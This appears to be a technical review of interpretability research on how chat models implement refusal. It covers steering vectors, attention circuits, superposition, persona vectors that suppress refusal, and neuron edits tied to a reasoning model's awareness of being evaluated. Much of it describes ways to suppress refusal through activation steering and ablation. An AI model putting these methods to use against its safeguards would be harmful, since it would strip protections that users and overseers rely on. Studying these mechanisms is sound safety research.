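The overlap between smaller and larger circuits was consistently about 90% or more. This measure divides the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit, which makes a high value easier to reach. If a 300-edge circuit in Gemma shares 270 edges with a 900-edge one, the overlap is 90%, although the larger circuit has 630 edges that the smaller one lacks. Chance can't explain the result, however, since 300 random edges would overlap by only about 10%.

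Distinct refusal directions can work through the same mechanism, though researchers often treat them as evidence of distinct mechanisms. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, but they have the same effect if later components respond only to the first coordinate. Much of a real steering vector may be similarly unused, since Cheng and colleagues could set most entries to zero without losing much of the effect. The cones and independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found could also act through a single circuit, although nobody has traced their circuits.

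The three vectors are less independent than their cosines suggest, because Cheng and colleagues trained the two learned vectors on answers the models gave to harmful requests while steered with the difference-in-means vector. This could explain some of the agreement. Vectors trained on answers from another source, or vectors that act at different layers, would provide a stronger test.

### How attention passes the vector on

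Part of a head's response to steering is easy to calculate. The stream gains αs at every position, so the head copies αs from every position it attends to. Its attention shares add up to 1, so its output changes by

W_O W_V Σⱼ A(i, j) αs = α W_O W_V s

wherever it attends. The vector W_O W_V s is the head's steering value vector. With normalisation included, fixed learned weights first rescale the entries of s, and the result has a positive scale factor that depends on the text. Its direction is the same on every prompt.

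Cheng and colleagues used the model's output matrix to see which tokens these vectors promote. One of the learned vectors for Gemma mostly promotes tokens with no obvious link to refusal, such as "disambiguazione". A head in layer 16 turns it into a vector that promotes "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". Another head, in layer 17, writes a vector that promotes harm-related words only when its sign is reversed, so it seems to counteract the others. These word lists are only suggestive, because the researchers picked the clearest words from each head's top 20. The full list for the layer 16 head also contains the programming term "DockStyle".

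The freezing tests are more informative because they use full replies. The researchers blocked the QK circuits by holding attention shares at their unsteered levels, and blocked the OV circuits by freezing the heads' value vectors in the same way. In two narrower tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the input to either the value vectors or the MLPs. This removes the steering vector's direct effect on those components but leaves the changes it causes through earlier components.

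| Blocked route | Average loss (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| QK circuits | 8.83 | 3–15 |
| OV circuits | 64.00 | 47–96 |
| Steering value vectors | 47.00 | 17–86 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 45.17 | 23–76 |

The loss is the drop in the share of prompts on which steering worked, averaged over the three models and over harmful and harmless requests.

Freezing the OV circuits also blocks everything that earlier steered components pass to them, while the MLP test removes only a direct effect, so we can't conclude from the 64.00 and 45.17 that attention matters more than MLPs. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which are almost equal. In all three models, about half of the most important edges lead into MLPs, which Cheng and colleagues say they did not examine closely.

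The losses also can't be shares of a total. For harmful requests in Llama, steering worked on 85% of prompts before any blocking. Blocking the OV circuits lowered that rate by 60 percentage points, and blocking the direct effect on MLPs instead lowered it by 76. These losses add up to more than 85 points, so steering apparently needs both routes on many prompts. Some of the loss could also come from damaged text, because the researchers used a harm judge for harmful requests and phrase matching for harmless ones, and both methods count gibberish as a failure of steering.

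The small loss from freezing QK partly reflects how the researchers steered. A head's attention score for positions i and j is x(i)ᵀ W x(j), where W is its QK matrix. Adding s to both positions gives

x(i)ᵀWx(j) + x(i)ᵀWs + sᵀWx(j) + sᵀWs

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j. Attention shares depend only on differences between scores, so these terms cancel if we ignore normalisation and how the model encodes position. Only the third term can change where the head attends, so a vector added at every token has limited influence on attention, and the head would copy it from whichever position it attends to. But in an ordinary refusal, the harmful word is at one position, so some head has to attend to it. The freezing result is therefore compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that flattening the attention of a few heads can stop refusals.

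### Whether ordinary refusals use the same circuit

The circuit that carries a steering vector's effect may differ from the one that produces an ordinary refusal. It can't include anything before the steering layer, and important parts of the ordinary mechanism may be there. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) swapped activations within 120 matched pairs of sensitive and control prompts to find heads that trigger refusal in unsteered models. The strongest candidate was in layer 13 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 17 in Qwen3-8B. Cheng and colleagues steered Gemma at layer 15 and Qwen at layer 20, so their circuits exclude both heads.

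Frank then removed each candidate and measured how much later heads contributed directly to the refusal score. The contribution fell for two of the three later heads tested in Gemma and five of the six in Qwen. Ranking heads by direct contribution to the output would have missed the Qwen candidate, which came 292nd out of 1,152.

These heads are small parts of the mechanism, however. Replacing the Gemma head's activation with the one from the control prompt closed only 8.45% of the gap between the two runs, and doing the same in Qwen closed 1.13%. The Qwen prompts concerned topics that are politically sensitive in China, and the model openly refused only 9 of the 120, so its head may have more to do with censorship than with refusing harmful requests. Frank tested replies to harmful requests in a third model, Phi-4-mini. Intervening on its candidate head left 32 of 33 refusals, while intervening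 on ten heads spread over several layers left 8.

After the steering layer, the steered and ordinary circuits are more likely to coincide, at least for harmful requests. The model refuses these requests without steering, and subtracting the vector cancels some of the signal that produced the refusal. The edges that carry this change to the output must therefore have been carrying the ordinary signal. This argument covers only the part of the ordinary signal that lies along the vector. It doesn't apply when steering makes the model refuse harmless requests, because steering then creates a signal that was absent.

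Experiments on other tasks give reason for caution. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then tried to restore the right behaviour. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. Steering at one layer achieved 54% (Qwen) and 82% (Llama) of the effect of copying activations, at that layer and every later one, from a run with correct examples. Copying the activation at the steering layer alone achieved less than 2%.

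The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled runs, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to that length. Evidently, they did not work by recreating the state the models normally reach at that layer.

The problem is probably less severe for refusal. Cheng and colleagues added the difference-in-means vector at its original length, which is a natural size at the position it came from. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also recovered most of a lost refusal signal by restoring naturally occurring projections. But ordinary prompts may never produce the same signal at every token of the prompt and reply. A direct test would swap activations along the circuit's edges between runs on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then measure how much of the difference in refusal those edges carry.

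### A compliant persona that blocks refusal in late layers

Even a strong refusal signal can fail to produce a refusal if something interferes with it in later layers. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed a persona vector, the average difference in activations between instructions to answer fully and instructions to be evasive. They added it at layer 20 and measured refusals of 313 harmful requests, then combined the vector with other interventions.

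| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
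| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, with random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal under the compliant persona, but the persona stops late layers from expressing it. If so, the effect of a refusal direction depends on later processing as well as on its strength. Not all of the lost refusals became harmful answers. In Llama, 56.2% of replies under the persona vector were neither refusals nor harmful, and Zhong and Li describe such replies as typically incoherent or off-topic.

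Two of the removal results follow almost automatically from the design. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 simply cancels the addition made there, and removing it at layer 18 comes too early to affect that addition. The results for layers 22 and 24 are more informative. At layer 22, most of the persona's influence still depended on its direction. By layer 24, removing the direction restored only some of the refusals, presumably because other components had already responded to it. Because the vector is added at layer 20, it also acts after any refusal signal from earlier layers. The experiment therefore shows that late interference can block refusal, but not that a persona set by ordinary text blocks it at the same stage.

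Another possibility is that the persona vector cancels the refusal signal. Zhong and Li reject this because the vector's cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a long vector can cancel a lot even at a small cosine. For example, adding a vector of length 30 with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the projection on the refusal direction by 5.4.

The best evidence against cancellation is that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 didn't help, since a stronger signal should have survived the subtraction. However, this combination seems to have damaged the output. Llama Guard 3 classified 98.1% of Llama's replies as unsafe, yet they averaged 0.01 on a 0-to-3 scale of harmful information. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate kind of failure. Measuring the projection on r just after layer 20, with and without the persona vector, would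 show how much of the signal survives.

### Later layers and written reasoning

Late layers also influence the form a refusal takes. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two sets of features in Gemma 2 9B, one that induces the language of content safety and another that induces deflections about the model itself. The effects of ablating each set were most distinct at layer 20. At layer 31, ablating the content-safety set also affected prompts that belonged with the other set, although the confidence interval for that effect only narrowly excluded zero. The same ablation turned some first-person refusals into impersonal warnings that a request was dangerous. These results could mean that separate detectors feed one late stage that produces refusal language, much as different steering vectors can act through one circuit. They could also come from two separate circuits that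 overlap only in their wording.

A reasoning model's answer also depends on the reasoning it writes first. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that this reasoning partly counteracted steering unless the model rewrote it while being steered. Reasoning written under steering also affected the answer after steering stopped, so the text itself carries a refusal signal.

Weng and colleagues saw a similar difference without a steering vector. With reasoning off, copying attention outputs from runs on harmful requests into runs on harmless ones sharply increased refusals in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. When the models reasoned first and the researchers copied the outputs just before the answer, refusals per 100 requests rose only from 7 to 9 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 in Gemma 4 12B.

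## What superposition implies for locating refusal

Many of the components that researchers have linked to refusal also affect other behaviour. For example, about 15,000 of the neurons that Chen and colleagues found important for safety were also important for helpfulness. Superposition is the usual explanation for this kind of overlap. It is a good reason not to treat single neurons as units of refusal, but it doesn't show whether refusal is located in components or directions.

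### More features than dimensions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how this happens. They trained small networks to pass n feature values x through a layer with fewer than n dimensions and then recover them:

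h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important features in a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

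The cost of overlap is interference. If a later component reads feature i by projecting h onto the feature's direction wᵢ, and all directions have length one, it gets

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ

where the sum is what leaks in from the other features.

In a large space the leakage can be small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-2-7b-chat's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 1/64, positive or negative. Arranging the directions carefully would hardly reduce this, since a bound in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* implies that with ten times as many features as dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine can't fall below about 1/67. If 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1, they typically shift the reading of another feature by about √100/64 ≈ 0.16, which a threshold can filter out. If 4,096 are active, the shift is about 1,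 as large as the feature itself, so superposition works only if most features are inactive most of the time.

It is unclear whether chat models store refusal in superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, rarely active features tended to share dimensions, while important ones were more likely to get their own. Refusals are rare in ordinary text, but safety training makes them important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions, but this is a conjecture, not an experimental result. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their findings generalise to real networks.

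### Why an edit for refusal can disturb other behaviour

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features as directions 120° apart: refusal at (0, 1), French text at (−0.87, −0.5) and program code at (0.87, −0.5). The second neuron is polysemantic because its value changes with all three. When only one feature is active, projecting onto the three directions gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so the active feature is recovered exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and later components receive the same values as when no feature is active.

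Setting the second neuron to zero removes refusal, but it also lowers the reading for French text from 1 to 0.75. Removing the refusal direction has the same side effect here, because that direction lies exactly along the second neuron. In general, removing a direction r removes a fraction c² of any feature whose cosine with r is c. This fraction is a quarter at c = −0.5, but only 1/4,096 at c = 1/64.

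In a large layer, directions have a clear advantage over neurons. The coordinates of a random direction are close to normally distributed. Those more than t standard deviations from zero make up some share p of all coordinates, and they hold

p + 2tφ(t)

of the squared length, where φ is the normal density. With t = 0.6, p is about 55% and the share of squared length is about 95%. If refusal and all other features pointed in random directions across 4,096 neurons, an experimenter would have to zero 55% of the neurons to cut the projection on r by 95%. This would also remove about 55% of every other feature. Removing r itself would delete the whole projection and almost nothing else. This may be part of the reason why removing a refusal direction often leaves benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while the neurons that Yan and colleagues zeroed also mattered for mathematics.

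Features with related meanings overlap much more than random ones. At the cosines of 0.4–0.6 typical in Gemma 2, removing the direction for one kind of refusal would also remove 16–36% of another. Chance-level overlap also can't explain why removing r lowered Phi-4-mini's general-knowledge score by 22 points.

Steering causes more interference, because the side effect grows with c rather than c². Adding 30r shifts the reading of a typical unrelated feature by 30/64, or about 0.5. Among a million features in random directions, about 30 would have a cosine above 1/16 with r, and their readings would rise by at least 30/16, or about 1.9. The shift also occurs at every token, whereas a network in superposition relies on interference being rare. This could help explain why O'Brien and colleagues saw benchmark scores collapse even when they amplified a feature for Western philosophy.

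Heads can be polysemantic for the same reason. Each head in Llama-2-7b-chat writes to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, so a head that carries more than 128 features must let them overlap. Cheng and colleagues suggest that superposition may explain why one Gemma head counteracts refusal steering, because expressing a concept through some heads may force others to express its opposite. They did not test this. The head may instead routinely dampen the signal, like many of the components Ahmad and colleagues measured.

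Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with spare dimensions. The neurons that matter for both safety and helpfulness therefore don't show that the two have overlapping directions. The survey also cites evidence that the texts that most activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those that most activate a trained neuron. A coherent set of top-activating texts is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a refusal neuron.

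### What superposition leaves open

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute absolute values with features in superposition, which shows that circuits can work even when they share neurons. They hypothesise that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones in which each neuron has one meaning. If so, a refusal circuit that is compact in the larger network might be spread over shared heads and neurons in the real one. Ablating those heads and neurons could still stop refusals, but it would probably damage other circuits too.

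Superposition also doesn't imply that refusal is a single direction. If anything, it gives a model room for extra directions, so there could be separate ones for weapons, fraud and missing information. It does change how to interpret a small cosine. The cosine of about 0.1 between Llama 2's harmfulness and refusal directions is more than six times the typical value for unrelated directions, so the two are probably related, though only weakly.

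A difference in means need not be a pure feature either. If activations are sums of features, then

d = Σⱼ (mean of xⱼ on harmful prompts − mean of xⱼ on harmless prompts) wⱼ

and every feature whose average differs contributes. Suppose refusal differs by 4 and 100 minor features of topic and tone differ by 0.4 each, all at right angles. The minor features add up to a vector of length √(100 × 0.4²) = 4, so d has a cosine of only 0.71 with refusal, even without any superposition. The method can also miss features altogether. One that is always 2 on harmless prompts but either 0 or 4 on harmful ones, equally often, has the same average on both and drops out of d.

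A linear probe can also miss a feature that is present. Two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that if the two are independent and equally common, a linear readout explains at most half the variance of each, however rarely they are active. A ReLU readout explains nearly all of the variance when both are rare. A model's own neurons could therefore use a refusal feature that a linear probe reads poorly.

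### Circuits that are sparse in neurons

Superposition pushes features away from single neurons, but the architecture of an MLP layer favours alignment with them because the layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. Researchers therefore call the neuron axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no built-in privileged basis, but training could still favour some of its coordinates, because common training algorithms adjust the size of each weight's update separately.

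In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a circuit needs. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where, for example, "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" calls for "is". They ranked neurons by estimated effect on the gap between the two verbs' logits, then set all neurons outside the circuit to their average values. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to preserve almost the whole gap. Ablating those neurons instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller.

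Circuit size depended heavily on the choice of axes. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. This makes sense because a single active neuron usually produces non-zero values in thousands of those coordinates.

Single neurons sometimes had clear roles. The researchers also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. Changing the activation of one neuron, which an automatically generated description linked to state capitals, could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state in most of 50 examples.

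These results weaken the case for ignoring neurons, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning. A test on paired sentences can identify the neurons that distinguish "parent" from "parents", but it doesn't measure what those neurons do in other text. Grammar may also be easier to localise than refusal. Liu and colleagues found no effective neurons for refusal in Gemma-2-9B.

### Steering with a fraction of the coordinates

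Two studies of refusal report sparsity in the coordinates of the residual stream, although superposition would lead us to expect none. Cheng and colleagues set most coordinates of their steering vectors to zero, keeping those with the largest average gradient, which measures how strongly a coordinate affects the next-token predictions that steering changes. The vectors retained most of their effect with about 85% of coordinates set to zero in Gemma 2 2B, 96% in Llama 3.2 3B and 88% in Qwen3-8B.

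However, their two baselines did surprisingly well, even though neither uses information about how later layers respond. Steering still worked after about 40% of coordinates were removed at random, or about 80% when the smallest were removed first.

A simple explanation is that the effect depends on how much of the original vector is left. Keeping a random 47% of coordinates leaves about 47% of the strength along the original direction. Keeping the largest 16% leaves about 58% if the coordinates are normally distributed. The table applies this to Gemma's difference-in-means vector. The complete vector made the model refuse all 200 harmless requests.

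| Coordinates kept | Estimated strength left | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 47% | 91% | 100% |
| Random 67% | 67% | 99% |
| Largest 16% | 58% | 97.5% |
| Random 47% | 47% | 97% |
| Largest 5% | 28% | 52% |
| Random 16% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Largest 2% | 15% | 12.5% |

The refusal rate closely follows the remaining strength, however the coordinates were chosen. The other two models show a similar pattern. This does not require special axes, because the same calculation would apply after any rotation of the residual stream.

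Choosing coordinates by gradient worked better than the remaining strength predicts. In Gemma, the top 5% by gradient made the model refuse 93.5% of harmless requests, although the largest 5% leave at least as much strength as any other set of that size. Later components must therefore respond to some coordinates more than others. But this too could happen in any basis, since some axes will always lie closer than others to the directions that later components read. Repeating the selection in a randomly rotated basis would test this.

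Cheng and colleagues also found that their three kinds of steering vector shared more of the selected coordinates than chance would predict. They conclude that the vectors converge on a common low-dimensional subspace. But the gradients come from the same layers of the same model, so they should favour similar coordinates even for unrelated vectors.

The best evidence for special coordinates comes from an extreme case in Llama 3.2 3B. The difference-in-means vector still suppressed refusal with only 9 of its 3,072 coordinates left. On one test set, the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe replies was 87% with the full vector and 83% with the nine selected coordinates, but only 11% with the nine largest. The selected nine could hardly induce refusal, however. The model refused 4.5% of harmless requests with them, compared with 97% with the full vector. Suppressing refusal and inducing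 it evidently don't depend on the same coordinates. Part of the suppression could be damage to the model, though. Perplexity on ordinary text was 12.0 without steering, 15.8 with the full vector and 20.9 with the nine coordinates, and in Zhong and Li's experiment another judge from the Llama Guard series classified nearly useless replies as unsafe.

### Half the coordinates is about what a random vector needs

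Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal lies close to a limited set of coordinate axes in the residual stream, unlike a feature in superposition. They measured the projection onto the refusal direction using only the fewest coordinates that hold 95% of the direction's squared length. These made up 51–54% of the coordinates in their four models and worked about as well as the full direction.

A random vector would give nearly the same numbers, since about 55% of its coordinates hold 95% of its squared length. Siu and colleagues also found that about 10% of coordinates preserved up to half the effect. This isn't surprising either, because the largest 10% of a random vector's coordinates hold 44% of its squared length.

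In one of two controls, they used only the smallest coordinates, again about half of the total, and the effect almost disappeared. But these coordinates, which the mask left out, hold only 5–10% of the squared length. Using them removes only a small part of the refusal signal, so the intervention should fail in any basis.

The other control can't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of using the wrong direction. Siu and colleagues rotated the refusal direction at random, kept the same number of its largest coordinates, and recovered only 0.6–11.2% of the effect of the full, unrotated direction, compared with 97–102% before rotation. But they didn't rotate the activations, so the rotated direction was simply a random one. In Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, a random direction's typical cosine with the refusal direction is 1/48, so removing it would barely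 affect refusal even without a mask.

A fair control would rotate the activations and the direction together, apply the mask in the rotated coordinates, and rotate the result back. If the mask still worked with about 55% of coordinates, the original axes would have no special role. The calculation above makes this outcome likely.

The same study found some signs of special axes. The refusal directions have heavier tails than a normal distribution, with between one and eight extreme coordinates per model, while a random vector of that size would usually have none. This fits the nine influential coordinates in Llama. But if the model reserved certain coordinates for refusal, the components that build the direction should write most strongly to them. Siu and colleagues found that each component's largest outputs were in different coordinates, and suggest that the pattern emerges only when the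 outputs are added.

Coordinate sparsity and superposition are separate properties, so testing for one can't show whether the other holds. A direction that lay along a handful of axes could still be in superposition, because hundreds of other features might use the same axes. A direction with equal values in every coordinate could be at right angles to all other features and have no interference. Siu and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues for sparsity in the stream, but that work offers little support for it, because circuits were 100 times larger in the coordinates of MLP outputs, which are also the stream's coordinates.

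### Splitting the weights instead

If neurons are shared and directions can be mixtures, neither may be the right unit. Parameter decomposition looks for units in the model's weights. It writes a weight matrix as a sum

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and searches for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any input. In the simplest case, a piece has the form P = vuᵀ, so that it reads along u and writes along v:

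Px = v(u·x)

Removing this piece stops the model from turning u into v at that point. Other pieces can still write along v, and other components can still read u. Removing the direction v from the stream blocks everything that writes along it. Ablating a whole head also removes whatever else the head does. If one head both copies information about the word "bomb" and tracks quotation marks, a good decomposition would assign these jobs to different pieces. It might also combine parts of several heads into one piece if they always work together.

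Wei and colleagues removed rank-one pieces from Llama 2 that were similar to those in parameter decomposition. However, their pieces from any one matrix write at right angles to one another, so there can't be more of them than the matrix has output dimensions. Parameter decomposition can allow more, as superposition requires.

Parameter decomposition requires a much harder search. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that its demonstrations are still smaller in scale than those of sparse autoencoders. A useful test on refusal would be to find the parameter pieces from ordinary text, without using a refusal direction, then remove those most active on harmful requests and check both full replies and unrelated abilities. If removing a few pieces stopped refusals with less damage than ablating heads or removing r, there would be a better case that those pieces carry refusal than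 that the heads or r do.

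## Which account better predicts interventions

Researchers can compare the two accounts without first settling whether heads, neurons or directions are the right unit. They can ask which account better predicts what happens to refusal when someone changes the model. Suppose an experimenter plans to edit several heads. On the component account, the natural forecast is the sum of the heads' patching scores. On the direction account, it depends only on how far the edit moves the residual stream along the refusal direction r, whichever heads are responsible:

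component forecast = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

direction forecast = f(r·Δx)

Here sᵢ is the patching score of head i, Δx is the change in the stream, and f is a curve the experimenter measures beforehand by adding different amounts of r. If one account's forecasts came closer to the measured results over many edits, that would be evidence for that account. Nobody seems to have run this comparison for refusal, but several studies from 2026 contain parts of it.

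### What a fair test requires

A fair test has to meet five conditions:

1. Both forecasts concern the same model and the same prompts. Zeroing 50 neurons can do nothing in one model and more than halve the logit gap in another.
2. The experimenter makes the forecast before the intervention. An explanation that comes afterwards can fit any result, because if steering a head fails, one can always say that other heads compensated.
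3. The changes are of similar size. If adding 20r to the stream causes refusals and amplifying a head that writes 0.5 along r does not, the difference may have nothing to do with heads or directions.
4. The experimenter tries both to induce refusal and to suppress it, since many unrelated vectors can make a model refuse.
5. The results include refusals of harmless requests and scores on general tasks, so that damage to the model doesn't pass for control of refusal.

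Matching the edits by the length of Δx shows which one has more effect for the same size of change. Matching them by r·Δx shows whether the components have an effect beyond what they write along r.

The component forecast can also fail, because patching scores need not add up. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's patching score contains interaction effects as well as the effect that passes through the component itself. Suppose heads A and B are each 0 on harmless prompts and 1 on harmful ones, and the refusal score is A + B + 2AB. The score on a harmful prompt is then 4. Setting either head to 0 lowers it by 3, but setting both to 0 lowers it by only 4, and copying A alone into a harmless run raises the score by only 1. An experimenter who had measured only the drops of 3 would wrongly predict a drop of 6 from setting both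 heads to 0 and a rise of 3 from copying A.

### Three training methods and nine models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tested whether the structure of a refusal circuit predicts how well steering works. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, they took the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each to refuse in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example replies.
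- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe, which comes before the reply.
- ORPO teaches a model to prefer one reply over another.

SFT and Ra-SFT used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless. ORPO requires pairs of replies, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Differences between ORPO and the other two methods may partly reflect the data.

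The training method changed the refusal direction. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the Ra-SFT direction.

To find the circuits, the researchers copied activations from harmless runs into harmful ones and calculated

score = (gap after patching − gap on harmful prompt) / (gap on harmless prompt − gap on harmful prompt)

where the gap is the usual logit gap. A score of 1 means that the patch removed the whole difference between the runs, and a negative score means that the component had been working against refusal. They first patched the residual stream at each layer, then examined MLPs and heads in the five layers with the highest scores. The table shows the components that stood out.

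| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Several MLPs, none dominant |
| Gemma-2-9B | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, the dominant part of the circuit shifted from an attention head to MLPs. Head 25 opposed refusal under all three methods, but its score shrank from −0.33 with SFT to −0.20 with Ra-SFT and −0.15 with ORPO. A list of refusal components may therefore apply to only one trained version of a model.

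The search was almost certain to find only late components, because patching the whole residual stream near the output has a large effect no matter where in the model the refusal originates. Early-layer heads that respond to harmful words could not appear in these circuits.

The scores for Gemma also can't safely be added up. Ten components each score at least 0.24, which would sum to at least 2.4 times the whole difference between the runs, so their effects must overlap or interact. The ranking of these components was also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings had an average correlation with the original of only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for Ra-SFT.

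#### Steering whole layers

For Gemma and Qwen, the researchers steered either the five layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the residual stream or the five with the highest patching scores. At each chosen layer, they added that layer's difference-in-means vector, then counted unsafe replies to 250 disguised harmful requests. This comes close to directly comparing a measurement of the direction with a causal measurement of the network, although patching a whole layer doesn't single out a component. The table compares no steering with the greatest strength, α = 20. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

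| Model | Layers chosen by direction: unsafe replies | MMLU | Layers chosen by patching: unsafe replies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

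The researchers conclude that steering the layers where the direction is largest is consistently more effective. The results for Qwen with SFT support this even after allowing for the damage to general knowledge, since at α = 10 unsafe replies had already fallen to 15.6% while the MMLU score was still 59.5%. The results for Qwen with ORPO do not fit this conclusion, because at full strength, steering the layers chosen by patching reduced unsafe replies slightly more and left general knowledge intact.

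The Gemma results are weaker evidence than they look. Each figure comes from a single run on 250 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between the two sets of layers with SFT could therefore be due to chance. With Ra-SFT, the direction was also large in layers 36 and 37, but the researchers left these out to keep the two sets separate. The size of the change may also have differed between the sets. The researchers ranked layers by the length of the direction divided by the length of the stream, and if the steering vectors kept that scaling, the layers chosen by direction were changed more at the same α.

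Steering away from refusal also partly worked. In Gemma with ORPO, refusals of harmless requests fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while unsafe replies rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen with SFT, refusals of harmless requests fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, while unsafe replies rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

Llama gave no usable result. At α = 10, it scored 0% on MMLU with SFT and ORPO and 4% with Ra-SFT. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers.

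#### Steering single heads

The researchers then steered one head at a time, choosing heads with the strongest patching effects.

| Model | Head | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 25 in layer 30 | More refusal | Incoherent replies |
| Gemma, SFT | 14 in layer 40 | More refusal | Unsafe replies stayed close to 36% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 12 in layer 40 | Less over-refusal | Over-refusal rose from 30.8% to 33.2% |

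They did not try steering a single head in Qwen, where heads had little effect in the patching experiments. They conclude that steering one head is not enough for any of the circuit types. They attribute the failure in Gemma with SFT to self-repair, since all the other components had similar effects and could compensate.

These results don't show that circuit structure predicts steerability. Llama with SFT should have been the best case for the component account, because one head dominated its circuit. But the model repeated the question even at a strength of zero, when adding the vector should change nothing, so the test evidently measured a fault in the intervention. Gemma with SFT has a smaller version of the same problem. At zero strength, the layer and head methods should give the same rate of unsafe replies, but the rates were 43.2% and 36.0%.

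In Gemma, patching gave the wrong prediction. Replacing one component's output had moved the logit gap by at least 24% of the difference between the runs, but pushing one of the heads towards refusal did almost nothing. Self-repair may explain this, but the researchers proposed that explanation after seeing the result. The comparison with whole layers is also unequal, because five vectors added to the residual stream can build on one another, while a single head in layer 40 of 42 has little of the network left to influence.

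### How a refusal direction explains the side effect of a neuron edit

A study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, offers a much closer match in the size of the change. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which sometimes writes remarks such as "the user might be testing" in its chain of thought. They looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences with such remarks and the rest of the reasoning. Only 3 of the 147 sentences they used contained explicit refusal wording, so they were not selecting neurons for refusal.

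They then fixed each selected neuron at its average activation outside those sentences. The remarks nearly disappeared, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests. Fixing 10,000 of its 1.8 million neurons lowered the refusal rate on 440 requests from 59.7% to 54.0%.

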